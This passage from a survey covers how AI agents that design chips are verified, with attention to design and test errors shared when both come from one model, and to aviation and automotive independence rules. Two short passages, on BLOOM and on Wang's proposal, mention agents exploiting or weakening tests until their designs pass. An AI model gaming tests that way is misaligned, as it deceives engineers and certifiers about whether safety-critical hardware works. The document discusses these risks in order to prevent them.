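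*LLM-FSM* (2026) applies the same idea in the opposite direction to build a benchmark. A model describes a state machine in prose, a second pass reconstructs the machine from the prose, and an equivalence checker discards the example if the two machines differ in behavior. Here too, an example can pass because both steps rely on a convention that the prose does not state.

A round trip also does not test whether the original RTL was right. SpecLoop would accurately document the faulty watchdog as a timer that sounds after four low cycles, and anyone who wrote tests from that document would be testing the design against itself.

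### Searching passing tests for bugs

*Verify the Verifier*, by researchers at Texas A&M University, starts with a design that has passed all its tests, which is where most projects stop. In OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, the scoreboard for the pulse-width modulator checks a pulse only if its period is the expected one and silently ignores all others, which lets a bug in the period itself go unnoticed. The researchers use the term "scoreboard escape" for a bug that violates the specification but passes every test.

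Their system looks for escapes in five steps:

1. A program reruns selected tests and records every signal in the block, including internal ones, in a compact text form that loses no information.
2. A model called the Anomaly Cross-Checker compares this record with the specification and lists apparent contradictions. It never sees the RTL.
3. A second model turns the list into assertions.
4. A formal tool, JasperGold, tries to prove each assertion, with a time limit of 15 minutes.
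5. For each counterexample, a third model writes a test that reproduces it in the project's own testbench.

In the second step, the researchers asked the model which behaviors do not match the specification. They avoided asking whether the behavior was legal, because that question could lead a model to construct an interpretation under which it is.

The model that writes the assertions needs real signal names, so it sees some of the RTL, namely the statements that drive the suspicious signals. This is a compromise between writing assertions before the RTL and writing them after it, a trade-off that Zheng and colleagues describe. The behavior an assertion requires must come from the specification. The model may use the RTL only for names, connections between signals, and conditions that limit when a requirement applies. It must record each condition and explain why that condition does not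 contradict the specification.

Software enforces part of this rule, since the model's search tool returns only signal declarations. But the excerpt contains logic, quite possibly including the faulty line, and for that logic the model is only instructed to follow the rule. A limiting condition copied from a faulty line could exclude the case in which the bug appears.

To test the system, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to insert 564 one-line bugs into four OpenTitan blocks: the pulse-width modulator, a pattern generator, a controller for the SPI serial bus and a random-number generator. OpenTitan's own tests missed 241 of them. Removing duplicates, changes that made no difference, bugs the tests never exercised and some unusable cases left 68 candidate escapes.

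| Block | Candidate escapes | Confirmed | Assertions that exposed the bug | False positives | Other assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-width modulator | 24 | 15 | 28 | 27 | 6 |
| Pattern generator | 16 | 8 | 11 | 31 | 0 |
| SPI controller | 16 | 14 | 25 | 19 | 3 |
| Random-number generator | 12 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 41 | 71 | 86 | 10 |

The cross-checker flagged 55 of the 68 bugs, but the second model failed to write a usable assertion for 14 of them, so the system confirmed 41, or 60 percent. For 36 of those 41, it also produced a test in which the new assertion failed while OpenTitan's scoreboard reported a pass. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher than 60 percent, because some of the 27 unconfirmed bugs may not violate any written requirement. Bugs that remove a behavior were harder to catch than bugs that produce a wrong value. For example, the cross-checker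 missed one that stopped the random-number generator from ever raising its fatal alert.

Assertions written from the specification and signal declarations alone caught only 11 of the 68. The recorded behavior evidently helps a model decide what to check, but the comparison favors the full system because it ran separately on each buggy design, while the simpler version wrote one set of assertions per block.

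The scoring depends on having the original OpenTitan design as a reference, and a real project has no such reference. An assertion counted as a detection only if it failed on the buggy design, held on the original, and had a precondition that the original could reach. The 86 of 167 assertions that failed on the original counted as false positives. The system itself never uses the original, but without one, an engineer has to examine each failure and decide whether the design or the assertion is wrong. Every design in the experiment contained a bug, so in a mature design with few bugs left, a much larger share of the failures would be false alarms.

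The workload may be lighter than the count of 86 suggests. All 31 false positives for the pattern generator came from one contradiction, which an engineer could settle with one decision. The documentation says that disabling a channel resets it immediately, while the RTL lets it finish its pattern. On the four original designs, the cross-checker reported nine anomalies, and each was a real contradiction between OpenTitan's documentation and its RTL. Calling such an assertion a false positive assumes that the RTL is right, which is what verification is supposed to check.

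### One model in three roles

Claude Opus 5.5 performs all three of the system's model roles. If it misreads a requirement while cross-checking, it may well misread it again when writing the assertion. When the design is correct, the formal tool helps expose the error, because the wrong assertion fails and an engineer sees the disagreement. When the design contains the same misreading, the formal tool cannot help, because the cross-checker would treat the recorded behavior as normal and there would be nothing to turn into an assertion.

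The experiment hardly tests that second case. OpenTitan's engineers built the designs and GPT-4o-mini inserted the bugs, so the errors did not come from Claude Opus 5.5's reading of the documentation. The result of 41 out of 68 therefore measures how well the system finds errors made by others. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also written the RTL, the system could find a much smaller share of the errors caused by its misreadings.

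The model's training could also have helped it, because OpenTitan is public. The researchers reply that the bugs they inserted themselves cannot have been in the training data. But the model could still have memorized how the original blocks behave and detected the deviations. It did report contradictions in the originals, which suggests that it compared the behavior with the documentation, at least in those places.

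In a more direct test, Claude Opus 5.5 would write the four blocks using OpenTitan's documentation, and researchers would keep the versions with errors that the existing tests miss. They could then compare how many of those errors Claude Opus 5.5 and a model from another family each detect as cross-checkers.

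## Reference sources outside the model, and rules on independence

Expected results from a source that no model wrote cannot contain the model's misreading of the specification. Such sources are easiest to find for processors, because many companies build processors for the same instruction set, the standard that defines what each instruction does, and can share its manuals, simulators and test programs.

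### A processor checked against Spike

In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin describe how an AI system built a small processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. They work at Verkor, which develops the system. The user supplied a 219-word requirements document for a five-stage processor that runs the basic 32-bit version of RISC-V, an open instruction set. A subagent reviewed the design before coding began. The system then wrote the RTL, a testbench for each module and one for the whole processor.

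The expected results for the whole processor came from Spike, a RISC-V simulator that the user had named in the requirements. Spike runs a program one instruction at a time and records what the registers and memory should contain. The agent's testbench ran the same program on VerCore and compared the results with Spike's. The programs included MD5, which computes a checksum, and CoreMark, a standard benchmark.

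One comparison with Spike exposed a bug in how VerCore handled a jump. The instruction at address 0x2008 jumped to 0x2020, but VerCore had already fetched the instruction at 0x200c and executed it instead of discarding it. In Spike's record, the third register write put 0x3224 into register x2, whereas VerCore put 0x300c into x5. The agent traced the mismatch to the logic that discards instructions.

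Spike's values do not depend on how the agent understood RISC-V, but the agent wrote the comparison code, so it decided what to compare. For example, its design suppresses writes to register x0 to keep them out of the comparison. This is harmless because x0 always contains zero, but a similar exclusion elsewhere could hide a real error. The paper names no outside reference for the module testbenches.

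Spike also has no model of VerCore's pipeline or cache signals, so it cannot show whether a result appears in the right clock cycle. The comparison covers only the instruction sequences in the test programs. Krishna and colleagues report no formal proof, standard compliance suite or manufactured chip. They describe the processor in their title as capable of running Linux, but do not report trying to run it.

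### Behavior that simulators leave out

A simulator can also simplify parts of the instruction set. *VSPECTOR* (Jia, You and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from XiangShan, an open-source RISC-V processor with counters that record events such as cache misses. When a counter overflows, the processor must set a flag and eventually request an interrupt. XiangShan makes the request for only one clock cycle. If software writes to the interrupt register in that cycle, the write takes priority and the request is lost. The flag stays set, which blocks any further request from that counter.

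Comparison with a simulator could not expose this bug. Spike and NEMU, another RISC-V simulator, keep these counters at zero, as the specification permits, so the counters never overflow. A direct comparison would report an error after every correct overflow in the design. To avoid these false alarms, XiangShan's test framework copies the interrupt bit from the RTL into NEMU, so the expected value of that bit comes from the design being tested.

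To trigger another XiangShan bug, a program had to set up two-stage address translation, use a translation, change it in memory, and issue a particular instruction with one of two reserved bits set. It then had to use the old address again. A tool that generates random programs and compares their results with a simulator's did not find the bug in 24 hours.

Jia and colleagues found both bugs by using the official RISC-V specification as the reference. Their system has a language model extract one rule at a time, find the RTL that implements it and judge whether the two agree. The system reported 217 violations on XiangShan and CVA6, another open-source processor. The researchers confirmed 148 by hand and traced them to 73 distinct bugs, 42 of them previously unknown. Developers have fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11.

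The specification is independent of the RTL, but a model still has to interpret it. As in the OpenTitan experiment, the model was used to look for errors that others had made.

### Ready-made proofs and protocol checkers

The open-source framework riscv-formal uses formal property checking instead of test programs. It includes a formal description of RISC-V instructions. The processor's designer adds a port that outputs each completed instruction, the values it read, its result and the address of the next instruction. A formal tool then searches for any sequence, up to a chosen number of cycles, in which the output contradicts the description. VerCore's faulty jump would fail such a check even if no test program contained it.

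The port, the cycle limit and the assumptions about memory still come from whoever sets up the proof. If an agent wired the port to report what an instruction should have done, the proof could pass without testing what the processor did. The framework makes this harder by also checking that later instructions read the values the port reported earlier.

For circuits that communicate over a standard bus, a project can use a protocol checker from another supplier. The checker is a set of assertions that check the bus rules, such as the rule that a sender must hold its data steady until the receiver accepts it. Neither the design model nor the model that writes the tests has to interpret those rules.

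However, a protocol checker covers only bus traffic. The faulty DVBench circuit that read its data too late could comply with every bus rule and still store the wrong value. The project would still need a reference model to define what the circuit should store, and an AI might write that reference model.

### Long programs and programmable chips

In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol improve BOOM, a processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. BOOM is an out-of-order processor, meaning it can execute an instruction before earlier ones have finished. The agents made dozens of changes in less than a month. The resulting processor, BLOOM, ran the integer programs in SPEC CPU2017, a standard benchmark suite, 2.34 times as fast as BOOM in wall-clock time.

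The tests ran in an environment that the agents could not access or change. Each new version had to run a set of short RISC-V unit tests and 128 excerpts from SPEC programs, which together contained fewer than four billion instructions. If a version failed, a debugging agent edited the RTL. The researchers then ran the complete programs, more than 30 trillion instructions, on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. These runs exposed a few complex bugs that the agents could not fix without human guidance.

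No agent wrote the SPEC programs, and no agent could weaken the tests to make a design pass. But a program's final output is a coarser check than Spike's record of every instruction, because an error may never affect the output. Cui and colleagues do not mention comparing BLOOM with a simulator instruction by instruction.

The kind of test program matters as well as its length. For example, the agents changed the fence instruction, which makes earlier memory accesses take effect before later ones, so that it no longer waits for the processor to finish all earlier work. Mistakes in memory order matter most when several processor cores share data, but SPEC's integer programs run mostly on one core, so even 30 trillion instructions are weak evidence that this change is correct.

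In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo had agents both write and verify the RTL, while a human set the goals and approved the work. The agents developed a simple RISC-V processor into an out-of-order one that can handle three instructions at a time. The tests compared the address and register result of every completed instruction with a reference model.

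That reference model was a Python program made for the project, and Itoh and Kadomoto do not state who wrote it. If an agent wrote it, the processor and the model could share a misreading that Spike would have exposed. In some runs, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated and reviewed the work while a Qwen model wrote the RTL. The study does not measure whether using different model families exposed more errors.

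The FPGA was most useful for finding a performance problem. A change to the processor's branch prediction reduced the number of clock cycles in a 10-iteration run of CoreMark but increased it by 10 percent over 8,000 iterations. After iteration 237, the processor entered a slower state and never left it. Its answers were still correct, so comparing instruction results would not have revealed the problem. The FPGA test took 24.5 minutes, including the time to build the circuit, compared with almost four hours for simulation.

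The researchers would accept the final design only if a full simulation and two FPGA runs produced matching output. All three used the same RTL, so the match showed that the FPGA implemented it faithfully. CoreMark's checksums gave some outside evidence that the output was also correct, but only for that program's calculations.

### Designs without a standard reference

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes four later designs by Verkor's system. The outside references became weaker as the designs became less standard.

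| Design | Outside reference | What the agent still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption core | Validated encryption library and official test vectors | The testbench and about 100,000 random tests |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | NumPy, a widely used numerical library | A reference model based on NumPy and 918,000 tests |
| Addition of data inside a network switch | The user's detailed written rules | Testbenches that sent about 23,000 packets |
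| VerTQ, an accelerator for language models | Existing software for the algorithm | The hardware specification, testbenches and judgment of numerical differences |

AES has one correct output for every key and block of data, so the library's output is not open to interpretation. The adder treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NumPy normally keeps them, so the agent's reference model had to account for the difference. For the switch, the paper names no program that could predict the results of the new function.

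VerTQ implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model stores about earlier text. Krishna and colleagues knew of no existing hardware for it. The user gave the agent the published method, a software implementation and a short description of the goals, and the agent developed the hardware specification itself. The software can provide expected numerical results but does not define the circuit's internal signals or their timing.

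Even the numerical results did not have to match the software's exactly. The agent used 16-bit arithmetic in places to save space, so a correct circuit could give slightly different answers. The agent investigated each difference and judged most of them reasonable trade-offs. It also found a bug in a unit that calculates exponentials, and replaced the formula with a more accurate one.

This gives the agent a role it did not have with Spike. If the software gives 0.500 and the circuit gives 0.503, for example, someone has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. Here, the agent that chose the approximation also made that decision. If it is too lenient about its own approximations, a design error is more likely to coincide with a blind spot in the check.

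The tests were also short compared with intended use. The only test case that covered all 36 layers of the language model used a context of 64 tokens, because the simulation servers were too slow for more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that better equipment would allow a context of about 32,000 tokens.

Success on a standard processor is therefore a poor predictor of success on a new accelerator. Public RISC-V designs may also have been in the models' training data, which could have made VerCore easier to build. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious, but VerTQ is the better test of it because no public design was available to copy.

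### Register maps

Most blocks on a chip have at least some of their expected behavior recorded in machine-readable form. Software controls a block through registers, and a register map lists each register's address, its value after reset, and which bits software can change. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to turn this map into checks, so the values come from the map instead of a language model.

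Suppose the watchdog timer has a register for the number of cycles it should wait. According to the map, the register contains 4 after reset, software can change its lowest four bits, and the other bits always read as 0. The generated tests would work like this:

| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Read after reset | 4 |
| Write 1 to every bit, then read | 15 |
| Write 1, 2, 4 and 8 in turn, reading after each | 1, 2, 4 and 8 |

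AgentDV creates a software copy of each register from the register map, and this copy supplies every expected value. If the RTL resets a register to 0 but the map specifies another value, the first check fails, even if a model would have given 0 as the correct value.

But the map does not specify whether a value of 4 makes the alarm sound after four cycles without a kick or only after more than four. A model has to read the prose to write that test, so the original misreading can still end up in the test. In AgentDV, the model writes a verification plan of 10 to 20 items and a test for each. It then writes up to five more tests for parts of the RTL that the first tests missed.

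With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 80.9 percent of the runnable feature tests passed on nine designs without inserted bugs. The failures were presumably false alarms. On one AES design, the full suite executed only 37 percent of the lines. To encrypt a block, a test must load a key and data, start the circuit, wait and read the result, which simple register tests do not do. Goli and colleagues do not report how many bugs AgentDV detects.

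The map can also be a shared source of error. OpenTitan's tools generate register hardware from the same kind of map that AgentDV uses for its checks. If an engineer enters the wrong reset value in the map, both the hardware and the value the check expects will be wrong.

### What the safety rules require

The main guidance for aircraft electronics is DO-254, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2000. ED-80 is its European equivalent. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) explains how companies can use DO-254 for custom chips. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* is the European counterpart to the FAA circular. The FAA circular is not law and allows companies to propose other methods.

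DO-254 grades hardware by how important its function is to safety, with level A the most critical. Levels A and B require independent verification, according to O'Reilly's textbook *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance*. A technical review by someone other than the author can provide this independence, and so can a tool.

The FAA circular adds several requirements that bear on shared misreadings:

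- For levels A and B, the company validates the chip's requirements independently, to establish that they are correct and complete.
- For the same levels, it writes down how the chip should behave in abnormal and boundary conditions.
- For levels A to C, it reviews every test to confirm that the test suits its requirement and that the tests together cover the requirements.

For the FIFO buffer, the second of these would require a rule for what happens when a read and a write reach a full buffer at the same time. The third could help a reviewer notice that a test contradicts that rule. The circular also makes clear that code coverage does not measure whether tests cover the requirements completely.

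Companies must also assess their tools. One option is to check a tool's output by "an independent means" that covers the errors the tool could introduce or fail to detect. If a tool generates tests and uses coverage to decide when verification is complete, the FAA treats it as a verification tool. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, interprets DO-254 as calling for more scrutiny of a tool that generates RTL than of one that only simulates it.

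The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) calls independent assessment the preferred method. Its examples include repeating simulation tests on a physical chip or on a dissimilar simulator. Both can reveal that the original simulator ran a test incorrectly, but both reuse the expected result written in the test. If an agent misread the requirement when it wrote that result, repeating the test will not reveal the error.

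A company can instead cite a tool's record on earlier projects, although for design tools this record is not enough on its own. The record generally applies to one version of the tool, and the company has to analyze what changed in any other version. This could be difficult for an AI model that its developer updates often.

EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, explains that the two highest levels of tool qualification further separate roles, so the people who developed a tool should not write its validation cases.

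ISO 26262, a separate standard for cars, sets levels of independence for confirmation measures, which are reviews, audits and assessments of a project's safety work.

| Level | Who carries out the measure |
|---|---|
| I0 | The measure is recommended; if the company carries it out, a different person does so |
| I1 | A different person from the one who created the work |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
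| I3 | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The required level of independence depends on the measure and the safety risk. For example, the functional safety assessment requires I3 for ASIL D, the highest risk class. These levels do not require a different person to write every testbench.

### Whether two agents on one model would satisfy the rules

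These rules predate AI systems that write both RTL and its checks, so applying them to such systems requires interpretation. On a literal reading, a second agent cannot replace a reviewer where the rules require a different person, however different the two agents' instructions are. The higher levels of independence in ISO 26262 depend on the reviewer's superior and department, so they make little sense for agents, which have neither.

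A company could argue that both agents are tools, since DO-254 allows a tool to provide independence. It would then have to show that the second agent can catch errors the first might introduce. Two agents on the same model seem poorly suited to this because they may share the same errors. The FAA's example of a dissimilar simulator suggests that the second tool should differ from the first in relevant ways. Still, the circular does not prohibit using two agents on the same model, and a company could propose it with evidence that the checking agent finds the design agent's errors.

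A more likely problem is a project that meets the wording of the rules without achieving independence. One engineer could direct an agent that writes the RTL while another, perhaps in a different department, directs an agent that writes the tests. If both agents run on the same model and neither engineer works out the expected behavior from the requirements, one model has interpreted the specification for both the design and the tests. The rules separate people because people interpreted specifications when the rules were written.

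Reviewing every test against its requirement would reduce this risk, but only if the reviewer reads the requirement before accepting the model's interpretation. That takes time, and in their paper on Design Conductor 2.0, Krishna and colleagues identify human review as the main bottleneck in their work.

### Tool suppliers and their critics

The three leading suppliers of chip-design software offer agents for both design and verification. Synopsys' *Long-Horizon Domain-Specific Agents Across Silicon to Systems* describes a single product that interprets the specification, generates RTL, creates the testbench and works toward full coverage. Siemens describes one layer that coordinates agents across RTL generation and verification. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists similar functions for Cadence's ChipStack, including automated repair.

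The suppliers present this combination as an advantage. In July, Synopsys (2026) announced a verification agent that it said could produce validated RTL up to 50 times faster and increase coverage by 20 percent, compared with workflows without its agents. In the same announcement, Tim Costa of NVIDIA, which helped develop the agent, said future AI agents would "verify their own work". Burke (2026) reports in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* that Siemens has also introduced "self-verifying agents".

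Neither of Synopsys's figures measures how many wrong designs pass. The company's agent also derives its verification goals partly from the design, which creates the risk of copying described earlier. The announcement does not discuss shared errors. Synopsys advertises checkpoints at which engineers can review the work of its design and verification agents, but whether those checkpoints expose a misreading depends on what the engineers check.

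Wang (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Between Spark and Silicon* for keeping the design and checking roles apart. Wang notes that different agents can share blind spots and proposes limits on what they control. An agent may suggest design changes and read test results, but it may not alter the requirements, the tests or the rules for accepting a change. If it proposes correcting a faulty test, someone else must review the correction as a change to the specification.

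Some researchers who build AI design systems support part of this separation. Cui and colleagues kept BLOOM's tests out of the agents' reach because agents can exploit weaknesses in an evaluation. In their first paper, Krishna and colleagues suggest that future teams do more verification work at the start, so that the agent receives an integration test before it writes the RTL.

Wang argues for the proposal without testing it experimentally, and does not claim that separate control makes errors statistically independent. Separate control would stop an agent from weakening a test until its design passes, but it would not remove a misreading already in the test.
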